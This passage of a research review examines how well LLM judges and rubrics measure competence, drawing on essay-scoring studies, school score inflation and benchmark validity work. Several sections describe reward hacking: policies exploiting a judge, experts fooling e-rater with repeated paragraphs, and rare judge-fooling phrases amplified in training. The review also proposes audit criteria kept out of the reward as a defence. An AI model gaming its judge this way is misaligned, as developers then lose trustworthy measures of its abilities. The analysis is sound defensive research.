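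| Grade | Zero-shot, plain → ECD | Few-shot, plain → ECD | Chain-of-thought, plain → ECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.626 → 0.679 | 0.700 → 0.814 | 0.500 → 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.635 → 0.727 | 0.691 → 0.845 | 0.524 → 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.639 → 0.706 | 0.710 → 0.886 | 0.547 → 0.671 |

The ECD version did better in all nine comparisons. With few-shot prompts, the share of essays on which the model matched the human score exactly rose from 43% to 60% in grade 6 and from 53% to 79% in grade 8. With 500 essays in each grade, differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, the model agreed with the human scores less than the two human raters agreed with each other (kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 on the full set of essays).

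The plain chain-of-thought prompt did worst. With it, the model gave a score of 2 to about 59% of the essays, whereas people gave a 2 to 20%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning steps are less useful when the model has no clear standard to apply. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding the same steps to the ECD prompt also lowered its kappa in every grade. The steps cover clarity, development, organization and language but omit the use of the source story, which the rubric includes, so they may have led the model to give that part of the construct less weight.

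All six prompts contain the same rubric, so the experiment tests only whether ECD helps a judge apply existing criteria. Brennan's bake-off would test whether ECD leads people to write better criteria, if researchers ran it on rubrics.

### Is it ECD or a longer prompt?

In the grade 6 prompts printed in the appendix, the ECD versions differ from the plain ones in many ways at once. They define the skill and instruct the model not to reward anything outside it. The model must first check whether the essay deserves a 0, for example because the student copied the source, and must not give credit for length unless the extra text adds evidence. It must also write down the evidence and its reasoning before giving a score, which the plain zero-shot and few-shot prompts don't require.

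The few-shot versions use the same five example essays. The plain prompt includes only each essay's score, and the ECD prompt adds a note of 100 to 200 words on the relevant features and the reasons for the score. For example, the essay that scored 3 fell short of a 4, according to its note, because its language wasn't precise enough and it had too many errors.

Without examples (zero-shot), the ECD text raised kappa by 0.05 to 0.09. With the examples and notes, it raised kappa by 0.11 to 0.18. If the effects add up, these results suggest that the instructions account for about half of the few-shot gain and the notes for the rest.

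The notes seem to matter most for the best essays. People gave the top score, a 4, to 294 essays across the three grades. The model also gave a 4 to 38 of them with the plain zero-shot prompt and to 58 with the ECD version. Adding scored examples to the plain prompt raised the count from 38 to 53, while adding the same examples with explanatory notes to the ECD prompt raised it from 58 to 151.

An experienced teacher who had never heard of ECD might have written similar notes. Jonsson and Svingby had already linked example responses to reliable scoring by people, and annotated examples are a normal part of training human raters. Xiong and colleagues didn't test a prompt of the same length with ordinary expert explanations, so their experiment can't separate the effect of ECD from that of careful, detailed instructions. Comparing notes from teachers who used ECD with notes from teachers who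 didn't could separate the two effects.

ECD does give a reason to include each part. The warnings about copying and length describe alternative explanations of the kind that designers list in domain modeling, and the notes are worked examples of the argument from evidence to score. Designers who use ECD plausibly remember to include such things more often, but the experiment is much stronger evidence for the finished prompt than for that claim.

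The result also rests on only three writing tasks, one per grade, all of which asked for narratives based on a passage. The 1,500 essays allow a fairly precise estimate of the gain on those tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much it would vary across other tasks, such as scoring medical advice. Xiong and colleagues used only one model, and they acknowledge that the advantage may not carry over to less structured work.

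The exact kappas may also depend on which essays were chosen. Xiong and colleagues write that their samples kept the score distribution of the full set, but their appendix shows about 100 essays at each of the five scores. Kappa tends to be higher when scores are widely spread, so if the full set had more essays with middle scores, as writing tests often do, kappa would probably be lower in ordinary use. This matters more for judging whether 0.81 is good enough than for comparing prompts on the same essays.

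### What agreement with people leaves open

A judge that matches human raters also reproduces their mistakes. A model that perfectly matched the raters in Western Australia before the rubric changed would have produced the same three peaks, and its kappa of 1 would not have revealed the problem.

*Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting several other kinds of evidence. Designers should document how the task and the rubric relate to the construct, ideally starting from a framework such as ECD. Experts should review responses at every score level, and researchers should check whether the model gives the same scores when it scores the same responses again later. The scores should also correlate moderately with scores on other parts of the test and be fair to different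 groups of students.

Casabianca and colleagues ask for more evidence to support scores from generative models than scores from older software. Experts chose the features that the older software measured and could link each one to the rubric, but nobody can trace a language model's score through billions of parameters in that way. The written reasons required by the ECD prompts help with review, but a model can write a sensible reason for a score it reached in some other way.

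The experiment is encouraging for reward design because a developer can apparently reduce judges' errors by explaining what the criteria exclude and annotating a few examples. This takes little work when many prompts share a rubric, but much more when each prompt has its own.

Nobody trained a model on these scores. The students wrote their essays for human readers and had no reason to tailor them to GPT-OSS-120B, so the kappas measure the judge's accuracy on essays that weren't written to exploit it. A policy trained on the judge's scores could adapt to it, much as people have deliberately written nonsense to fool older essay-scoring software.

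## What happens to educational tests when scores are rewarded

When schools are under pressure to raise scores on a particular test, the scores often rise much faster than students' knowledge. Researchers call this score inflation. They usually look for it by comparing gains on the rewarded test with gains on an audit test, which measures roughly the same construct but carries little or no reward. If students have learned more mathematics, scores should rise on both tests.

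The worry that tests distort teaching is older than modern school accountability. E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized achievement tests, warned in 1951 that the behaviour a widely used test measures tends to become the real objective of teaching. The social scientist Donald Campbell later made the point more generally: the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more they distort both the number and the activity it is meant to monitor. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, argues that test designers mostly kept working as if stakes were still low.

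### Kentucky's gains on two tests

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced state tests with financial rewards and sanctions for schools. The program relied mainly on written answers and performance tasks, so it is a closer parallel to rubric-based training than a multiple-choice exam would be. All 30 questions analysed from the 1996 eighth-grade mathematics test required students to produce their own answer, and scorers could give partial credit.

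Kentucky's legislature had also told the test designers to follow the frameworks of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students in each state and has few direct consequences for their schools. NAEP was therefore an unusually good audit test.

Koretz and Barron (1998), in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, examined how much of the improvement on Kentucky's state test was real. After three years, gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. An earlier comparison found that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years but did not rise on NAEP.

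Lee, McIntire and Coladarci (2004), in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI States*, compared the 1992 and 1996 mathematics results separately and found much the same. The share of Kentucky fourth-graders classed as proficient rose from 5% to 14% on the state test and from 13% to 16% on NAEP. The NAEP increase could be due to chance. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, report similar gaps elsewhere.

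| Test and period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.32 | 0.08 | Lee and colleagues |
| Kentucky, grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.38 | 0.06 | Lee and colleagues |
| Maine, grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.39 | 0.03 | Lee and colleagues |
| Maine, grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.34 | 0.16 | Lee and colleagues |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | over 0.5 | under 0.1 | Ho and Polikoff |
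| Average of 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Ho and Polikoff |

The figures are in standard deviations, except those for Kentucky, which use Cohen's *h*, a standardized measure of change in a percentage.

A gap like this doesn't prove inflation, because weaker students may have stopped taking one of the tests, or students may have started trying harder on the state test. Lee and colleagues add that both states changed their test formats during the period, which weakens the comparison between early and late scores. But Ho and Polikoff point out that a difference between two tests can explain diverging trends only if that difference changes over time.

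There is also a dispute about how closely two tests should agree. A panel advising NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, reply that the panel confused the design of the state test with what it was supposed to measure. If students can solve a problem only in the state's usual format, they haven't learned what most people take the score to mean. Their argument is weaker where NAEP covers topics that a state never meant to teach, but Kentucky had chosen to follow NAEP's frameworks.

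Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that the evidence against high stakes is thin, and he blames score inflation on cheating and lax test security. He objects, for example, that the earliest study named neither the school district nor the tests. Cheating may well account for some of the inflation, but there is good evidence that teachers also inflated scores in legal, ordinary ways.

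### How teaching moves toward the test

Koretz and his co-authors describe two of these ways, reallocation and coaching. Reallocation means spending more time on content the test emphasizes and less on content it leaves out. Suppose a mathematics course has four equally important topics, the test covers only two of them, and students have mastered 50% of each topic. Teachers then shift lessons toward the tested topics, where mastery rises to 70%, while it falls to 40% in the other two. The test score rises by 20 points, but average mastery of the course rises by only 5. An audit test covering all four topics equally would show a quarter of the gain, about the ratio Koretz and Barron found in Kentucky.

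Koretz and Béguin define the effective weight of each part of performance as the amount the score changes when that part changes, and compare it with the part's importance to the conclusion people draw. If both the score and the construct are weighted averages, the inflation in a gain is

$$\text{inflation} = \sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i$$

where $\Delta\pi_i$ is the change in performance on part *i*, $\lambda_i$ is its weight in the score and $w_i$ its weight in the construct. In the example, each tested topic contributes (0.5 − 0.25) × 20 = 5 points and each untested one contributes (0 − 0.25) × (−10) = 2.5, for a total of 15. The students really did get better at the tested topics. The error appears only when somebody treats the score as a summary of the whole course.

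Coaching teaches students to exploit incidental features of a test, so their scores can exaggerate their mastery even of topics the test covers. One New York standard required seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation. Over four years, the state asked five questions on it, and four of them showed four numbers in scientific notation and asked which was largest. A teacher could tell students to pick the number with the biggest raised figure and, in a tie, the one with the biggest leading figure. Students could then answer these questions correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

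Both strategies depend on tests being predictable. Koretz reports that New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests covered only 58% of the state's standards over three years, and a Massachusetts test covered 90%. Questions on the same standard can also be alike. Of twelve New York questions on applying percentages, eleven took one of two forms. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, examined tests in three states and found that students did better on standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years. This pattern is what one would expect from reallocation, though it could also arise if teachers teach the most important standards more thoroughly and states test those standards more often.

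Written tasks don't make a test unpredictable, because scoring rules can be as regular as questions. A teacher in a study of Vermont's portfolio assessments described the effect on lessons: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't." Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

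Koretz and Barron tested whether Kentucky schools had prepared students for particular questions that the state reused. If they had, new questions should have seemed harder than reused ones, especially in the schools with the largest gains. They found a modest effect in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. The method could not detect preparation that also helped with the new questions, which resembled the old ones.

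Closely aligning a test with its standards does not protect against score inflation. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz said that some of the most serious inflation in the literature came from Kentucky's standards-based program.

### Essays written to fool a scoring program

Teachers in these studies mostly changed what students practised, but writers can also take advantage of the scorer. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested this with e-rater, Educational Testing Service's automated essay scorer. They told writing experts how the program worked and challenged them to answer Graduate Record Examination prompts with essays that the program would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers also marked the essays, and the gap between their marks and e-rater's showed how well each attempt had worked.

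The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. One successful trick was to write a few paragraphs and repeat them many times. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might give inaccurate scores if a high-stakes test relied on it alone. In a later summary under the same title, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) write that newer versions of the program flag essays with this kind of repetition, though flags help mainly against tricks that someone has already noticed.

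A modern language model would probably notice the repeated paragraphs, but developers could still use the study's procedure to test a judge before training starts. The study shows how well-informed writers can exploit a scoring program, but not how often ordinary candidates do so. Candidates would need to know or guess how the program works, whereas a policy can find a weakness by trial and error.

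### Audit items inside the test

A separate audit test has practical drawbacks. NAEP covers only some grades and years, and students who know that a test doesn't count may not try. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed self-monitoring assessments, in which designers put audit items inside the rewarded test itself. Content audit items cover important material that the regular questions leave out, and style audit items test the usual material in an unfamiliar form. Inflation shows up as a difference between two gains:

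$$\text{estimated inflation} = (R_1 - R_0) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

Here *R* is performance on the regular items, *A* is performance on the audit items, and the subscripts mark the first and second measurements. The formula requires both kinds of item to be on a common scale, and putting them on one is the hardest part.

Koretz and Béguin's five designs differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test. If designers include them from the first year, they can measure how hard the audit and regular items are before anyone prepares for the test. But they have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers may learn to recognize the audit items. Designers who wait a few years can study test-preparation books and write audit items that target the patterns those books teach. But by then the regular items may already be easier than they should be, and nobody knows how hard the audit items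 would have been at the start. One solution is to give both sets to students in another state where the test has no stakes, if schools there will cooperate and the students will make an effort.

The first three trials, all in mathematics, had mixed results. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016) reports that the gap between regular and audit items was often related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as school poverty and whether a student had just missed the proficiency mark the year before. Other comparisons found nothing. Ho and Polikoff add that tests have little room for extra items, and that the missing content may have been left out because it is expensive to test. Audits also face a political problem, because schools and officials want large gains and an audit can only confirm or reduce them.

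In model training, the counterpart would be a set of criteria and prompts that never contribute to the reward. For the heart-attack prompts, a content audit criterion might check for false statements about the user's other medicines. A style audit might present the same danger in a message from a worried neighbour, or in a question about something else. Suppose the policy meets the rewarded criteria 50% of the time before training and 90% after, while its rate on the audit criteria rises from 45% to 55%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so 30 points did not carry over to the audit criteria. Some of that difference could arise because the audit criteria are harder to improve on. Developers could check this by comparing the two rates in stronger models that never trained on the rubric.

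Developers have a big advantage over school systems here because they can keep a copy of the policy from before training. If they think of a new audit criterion halfway through, they can apply it to the old copy to get the missing baseline. Kentucky could not retest its 1992 students as they were in 1992. The saved copy serves as the comparison group, as the students in another state did, and developers don't need to worry that low effort is affecting its scores.

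The audit needs a different judge from the one used in training, and its results can't be used in decisions that reward high audit scores. If a team trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best audit score, the team is rewarding high audit scores.

### Would ECD make scores harder to inflate?

Koretz wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence on whether ECD makes the harmful kinds of predictability better or worse. He thought the answer would depend on how designers used the method. Broad claims about what students can do let designers vary the questions, but claims tied to the exact wording of the standards would probably narrow the test and so inflate its scores. There still seems to be no direct comparison of score inflation on ECD-built and conventional tests.

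The Smarter Balanced consortium, a group of American states that built shared tests, adopted task models partly to make items more consistent across writers and years. Consistency makes scores easier to compare, but also makes tests easier to coach for. Koretz and Béguin describe a study of Graduate Record Examination items in which people generally found mathematics questions easier if they were close variants of other questions than if they shared only the mathematics.

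Rubrics derived from one competency model could end up rewarding stock answers. If several hundred heart-attack prompts share a criterion, developers can test the judge on it thoroughly, but the policy can also learn one sentence that meets it every time. Rubrics written separately for each prompt are less uniform. Designers could use the task model to vary the symptoms, the distractions and the form of a good answer while keeping the competence fixed, but evidence-centered design (ECD) does not require this.

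### Where schools and training runs differ

Teachers and students adapt to a test over months or years, and they have other goals. A teacher may cover an untested topic because it matters or because the students enjoy it. The policy being trained has no such competing goals, and training changes it directly according to the score. In a run of 500 updates, with 64 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, 256,000 responses would be scored. A student in a state testing program gets perhaps one score per subject a year, and the teacher has to guess which lessons produced it.

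Rare tricks are more dangerous in training than in educational tests. If one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that fools the judge, a run of about 260,000 responses will produce it about 26 times, even before any reward makes it more common. When that response earns full marks in a group of eight and the other seven earn nothing, its advantage is +2.65, so the update pushes strongly toward it. But a policy can't learn a trick that never appears in its samples. The experts who fooled e-rater could plan a strange essay from a description of the software, while an ordinary training run has to produce one by chance.

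Reallocation may also be milder in a model. Schools have a fixed number of teaching hours, so more time on tested topics means less on others. Model training has no such timetable, and training on one skill may improve a related skill that nobody scores. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model also gives some protection to abilities the rubric ignores. However, responses have limited length, so material that earns points can crowd out an unscored warning.

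School tests are predictable partly because officials need to compare this year's scores with last year's. Koretz and Béguin think making a whole test unpredictable would require too many new tasks and make such comparisons difficult. GRPO compares rewards only among responses to the same prompt, so its rewards don't have to be comparable from week to week. Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by the economist Derek Neal for schools to use two tests, a stable one without stakes to track progress and a changing one to evaluate teachers and schools. Developers could more easily adopt the same division, varying the rewarded criteria during training and keeping a fixed set of audit criteria out of the reward.

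## Checking AI rubrics and benchmarks against the competence they are meant to measure

Designers can find many faults in a rubric before training a model on it by comparing its criteria with a written statement of the competence it is meant to measure. Researchers have mostly made this comparison for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, and have recently begun to make it for rubrics. They have found undefined abilities, unexplained choices of data and doubtful weights. There is less evidence that starting from a stated competence leads to better criteria. The most detailed audit of rubrics also used a language model in place of human experts.

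### What benchmark designers say they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Keyword searches and a language model narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, and 29 experts then chose which to include and answered the same set of questions about each. In 78.2% of the papers, the designers defined what they wanted to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about two papers in five contained a widely accepted one. Of all the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

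These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, disputed definitions seem to be more common than missing ones. Alignment benchmarks often covered contested constructs, such as "harmlessness", and ECD doesn't settle which definition is right.

A definition also helps only if designers use it to choose the tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

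An earlier study, *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), examined three benchmarks in more detail. It adapted ECD into Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design, which divides benchmark design into five modules. Designers have to describe and justify their choices in each module and support the justification with evidence. Before starting, they have to state who will use the benchmark and how, because a score that is valid for one purpose may be useless for another.

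Two or three of the researchers completed a 20-question worksheet for each benchmark. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions from real users, SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks, and HELM applies measures such as accuracy, fairness and toxicity to 15 datasets.

| ECBD module | Counterpart in ECD | What designers specify | A gap in the case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Competency model | The abilities to measure | SuperGLUE's designers count causal reasoning as part of language understanding without defining it or explaining the link |
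| Content | Task model | The pool of test items | HELM's designers reuse BoolQ to measure social bias without explaining why its questions would reveal any |
| Adaptation | Presentation model | How to prompt or fine-tune each model | The designers of BoolQ and SuperGLUE leave this to users, which makes scores hard to compare |
| Assembly | Assembly model | Which items to use | HELM's designers take at most 1,000 items per dataset without describing how they choose them |
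| Evidence | Evidence model | How to score responses and combine the scores | Designers mostly justify their metrics as standard, or as what earlier papers used |

Most of these gaps are missing justifications. HELM also introduced a measure of racial bias that counts words associated with different groups, such as common Hispanic surnames, and compares the counts with an equal split. HELM published the word lists, but Liu and colleagues found little explanation of why an equal split was the right comparison. A rubric criterion can likewise be easy for a judge to apply but lack a justification.

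Test items can also fail in this way. One benchmark for stereotyping includes the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. A model may favour this statement because it is true, so favouring it is poor evidence of stereotyping. Designers who list other reasons a model might favour each statement would have a good chance of noticing this problem.

Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the three benchmarks, so the designers may have had reasons they didn't publish. The researchers also didn't test whether people who use ECBD build better benchmarks, and they leave that question to future user studies. They warn that designers may treat the worksheet as a box-ticking exercise.

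### A benchmark built from a list of competences

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) derives its criteria from the competence it is meant to measure. Developed by a team based mainly at Oxford University Press, it tests how well language models can help to design lessons, feedback and assessments for people learning English as a second language. It does not measure whether the students then learn more English.

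The researchers compared five professional frameworks for language teaching and drew up a list of 12 competences, divided into 31 narrower ones. They refined the list with help from experts and a pilot study, then wrote 1,000 tasks, each linked to one of the narrower competences. They varied the situations using 33 variables, including the learners' age and level, class size and the available technology. These variables serve as a task model.

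Each rubric has three layers. Consensus criteria apply to every task for the same narrow competence. Task criteria cover the particular situation and are written to be independent of the consensus criteria, so that a response doesn't earn credit twice for the same thing. Universal criteria cover matters such as privacy and suitability for the learners' age, and their weights depend on the situation. For example, age suitability has a weight of 10 for young children and 2 for adults.

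Reward designers could use this structure to limit the stock answers that shared criteria encourage. In the heart-attack case, every prompt in the main family could share the criteria for directing the user to emergency services, and each prompt could also have its own criteria for the user's symptoms and medicines.

To validate the benchmark, 221 practitioners from 45 countries rated 474 of its items. On a five-point scale, they gave the tasks an average of 4.42 for authenticity and the criteria 4.18 for adequacy, against the team's targets of 4.0 and 3.5. Both averages met their targets in all 12 competences. This is good evidence that the criteria look sensible to people who do the work, but it is easier to approve criteria than to notice what they omit. The study also doesn't show that using the list of competences improved the criteria, because nobody rated a second set written without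 it.

Practitioners had more trouble applying the criteria. They agreed on 89.8% of pass-or-fail verdicts, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.362. If both figures describe the same verdicts, chance would produce about 84% agreement, probably because most verdicts were passes. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed more closely with the practitioners' majority verdicts, with a kappa of 0.746. It is given a description of the situation along with the response. Xiong and colleagues likewise argue that a model scoring essays needs the task model to interpret them.

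Practitioners also passed the experts' own reference answers on only 80.9% of the criteria. Edgell and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of teaching. A simpler explanation is that some reference answers lack things the rubric requires, or that some criteria are unclear. Either would be a problem if the rubric were used as a reward, because a policy could score higher by moving away from the answers the experts considered best.

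The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 85.5%. Models almost always passed the consensus criteria about surface matters such as formatting and staying on topic. A criterion that every response meets cannot guide an update in GRPO, so deriving a criterion from a competence doesn't guarantee it will be useful in training.

### Whether models have separate competences

The skills listed in L2-Bench come from frameworks for human teachers, and they may not be separate, or may divide differently, in a language model. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) notes that models can fail at tasks people find elementary and succeed at tasks most people find difficult.

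Researchers usually investigate this with factor analysis, a statistical method for inferring a few hidden abilities from many test scores. The basic model is

$$x = Lf + e$$

where $x$ is the list of one model's scores on different tasks, $f$ is its hidden abilities, $L$ is how strongly each task depends on each ability, and $e$ is error specific to each task. If mathematics is a separate ability, scores on mathematics tasks should correlate with one another more strongly than with scores on history tasks.

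Models that score well on one benchmark often score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit categories from a theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, to the scores of 591 models, but could not get an acceptable fit and settled on a statistical model dominated by one general factor.

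In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that this general factor mostly reflects size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Kearns, who also worked on the benchmark review, analysed 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice problems. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change hands.

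Kearns changed the standard method in two ways. One was to let a model's size, $n$, influence each ability:

$$f = w \log n + \epsilon$$

where $w$ is the strength of the influence and $\epsilon$ is whatever size leaves unexplained. The other was to assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, flattening out near the level of random guessing and again near 100%.

The standard method gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Both changes together gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first concerned simple counting and reading formulas. The second combined logical deduction with sarcasm and humour, which most people would consider quite different skills. The third concerned keeping track of things over several steps.

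The results don't quite support Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size also produced three main factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the general factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity.

The new method also predicted scores on held-out subtasks better than a rival did in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. About 70% of that improvement came from one subtask, which concerns the timing of events.

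There is some evidence of distinct abilities inside the models. *UniCog* (2026) examined patterns of internal activity while models solved different kinds of problem. Most dimensions formed a shared core, but a small number were specific to one ability and matched the intended ability with a precision of 0.72. However, a distinctive pattern for one kind of problem doesn't show that a model's skill at it varies independently of its other skills.

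Researchers disagree about how to borrow human categories. Kearns thinks importing whole systems of them is misguided and prefers to build categories from the models' scores. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* treats human categories as a source of hypotheses that researchers must adapt and test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses factor analysis but calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

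This debate has limited bearing on rewards, because the studies compare different models, while a reward compares responses from the same model. The models that are best at recognizing a heart attack may also be best at telling people what to do about one, but a single response can still recognize the danger and then advise the user to wait. A reward therefore needs criteria for both skills, even if one factor explains most of the differences between models.

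A competency model for a reward also describes what users need. Someone with chest pain needs to know to call an ambulance, whether or not "direction" is a natural division of the model's abilities.

The objection is much stronger when designers treat one skill as evidence of another. An examiner may reasonably assume that a student who explains a procedure well can also carry it out, but that assumption rests on experience with people and may fail for a language model. Designers can test it by writing several criteria for each skill and grading the policy's responses against them. Verdicts on criteria for the same skill should correlate more strongly with each other than with verdicts on other skills. If they don't, the designers probably need to redraw the divisions between skills or replace some of the criteria.

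### Criteria that judges agree on

Agreement between judges is the easiest property of a rubric to check, but even this check is often missing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers by hand to cover particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. High agreement also doesn't show that a rubric measures the intended competence. In one benchmark Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A designer could have found this fault by testing a do-nothing response.

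Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use agreement to filter criteria automatically. If all the judges agree on a criterion for $a$ of the $n$ responses they score, its estimated consistency is

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + a}{2 + n}$$

so agreement on 18 of 20 responses gives 0.86. The procedure discards criteria below a threshold, then selects those that best distinguish the systems under test. On JudgmentBench, one of four benchmarks in the study, filtering raised agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. On a set of financial tasks, 49 selected criteria were enough to reach a target correlation that took 131 criteria chosen at random.

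The researchers acknowledge that consistent judging is not the same as expert endorsement, and that the procedure cannot recover a dimension missing from the original criteria. Pruning a training reward this way would also be risky. The procedure drops any criterion on which every system gets the same verdict, since it doesn't help rank them. "Does not recommend a lethal dose" would probably be among the first criteria dropped, and the reward would then no longer penalize a policy that began to recommend one.

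### Damaging rubrics on purpose

Checking whether criteria fit the competence is harder. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for scoring with rubrics, leaves this check to the rubric's designer because the software cannot enforce it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tried to automate part of the check. All ten authors have positions at Snorkel AI, which sells evaluation data and so has a commercial interest in the quality of rubrics.

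One of their main tools is the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe introduced in 1975. A panel of *N* experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

where $n_e$ is the number of experts who vote that it is. The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. With five experts, four votes give (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6.

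GPT-5.5, rather than human experts, cast the votes in this study. It read each task, invented five suitable experts with a one-line description of each, and voted on their behalf. For a task about cardiac care before patients reach hospital, the panel included a paramedic, a cardiologist and an auditor of clinical records. Because one model cast all five votes, they reflect the same knowledge and blind spots, without the differences in training and experience that five real experts would bring.

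The Rubric Failure Taxonomy (RIFT) lists nine types of rubric failure. To develop it, experts wrote critiques of 85 rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the critiques into types of failure, and the experts revised the types over four rounds.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A vague term has no standard attached | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
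| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check facts without an answer or source | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't list them |
| Non-atomic criterion | One criterion combines several requirements | A summary must be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criteria | Nothing covers a requirement in the prompt | The prompt asks for a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
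| Rigidity | A criterion is stricter than the prompt | A program must use one particular library when others would work |
| Redundant criteria | Several criteria reward the same thing | Three criteria all reward clear writing |
| Hackability | Superficial features can earn full marks | A recommendation must list ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misalignment | The rubric rewards the wrong thing | A haiku must include academic citations |
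| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor requirements outweigh the main one | A memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for the right decision |

Missing criteria are a form of construct underrepresentation, while hackable and misaligned criteria let in construct-irrelevant variance.

To find out whether measurements could reveal these faults, the researchers deliberately damaged 60 human-written rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line work. The first experiment covered every failure except miscalibrated weighting. The researchers damaged half the criteria in each rubric in eight different ways, producing 480 versions, and made another 240 by damaging a quarter or three quarters of the criteria in 15 of the rubrics. To make a criterion hackable, for example, a language model replaced its real requirement with something like a keyword or a minimum length.

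The researchers calculated 17 measurements for every rubric, including the average content validity ratio and the number of criteria. A simple statistical classifier then identified the type of damage from changes in those measurements. It was right for 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged rubrics, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. When asked to identify the type of damage directly, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 56.7% of the time.

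That comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, whereas Claude had only one rubric and the task. Unlike the classifier, Claude also had to recognize the 60 undamaged rubrics, and it did so only 18% of the time. On the damaged rubrics alone, it was right in about 61% of cases.

Comparison with the clean original matters most for detecting missing criteria, the fault that a competency model should help most to prevent. Five measurements changed reliably when the researchers deleted criteria. Four of them were counts of criteria, and a developer checking a new rubric has no complete version to compare those counts with. The fifth, which changed only modestly, measures how well the criteria cover a list of objectives that GPT-5.5 draws up from the task. This is much like a check against a competency model, but it cannot detect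 a gap in the rubric if the list has the same gap.

The results for hackable criteria are more encouraging. The average content validity ratio fell by about 0.7, more than for any other kind of damage, and the drop was similar relative to the spread of scores with a panel of three other language models. Chen and colleagues' earlier survey of rubrics reports that automated signals for a previous version of RIFT matched human experts' labels with an F1 score of up to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Automatic checks can probably catch crude shortcuts such as keyword counts, but they are less likely to catch a criterion that is both essential and easy to imitate, such as opening with "Call emergency services now", because a panel would correctly rate it essential.

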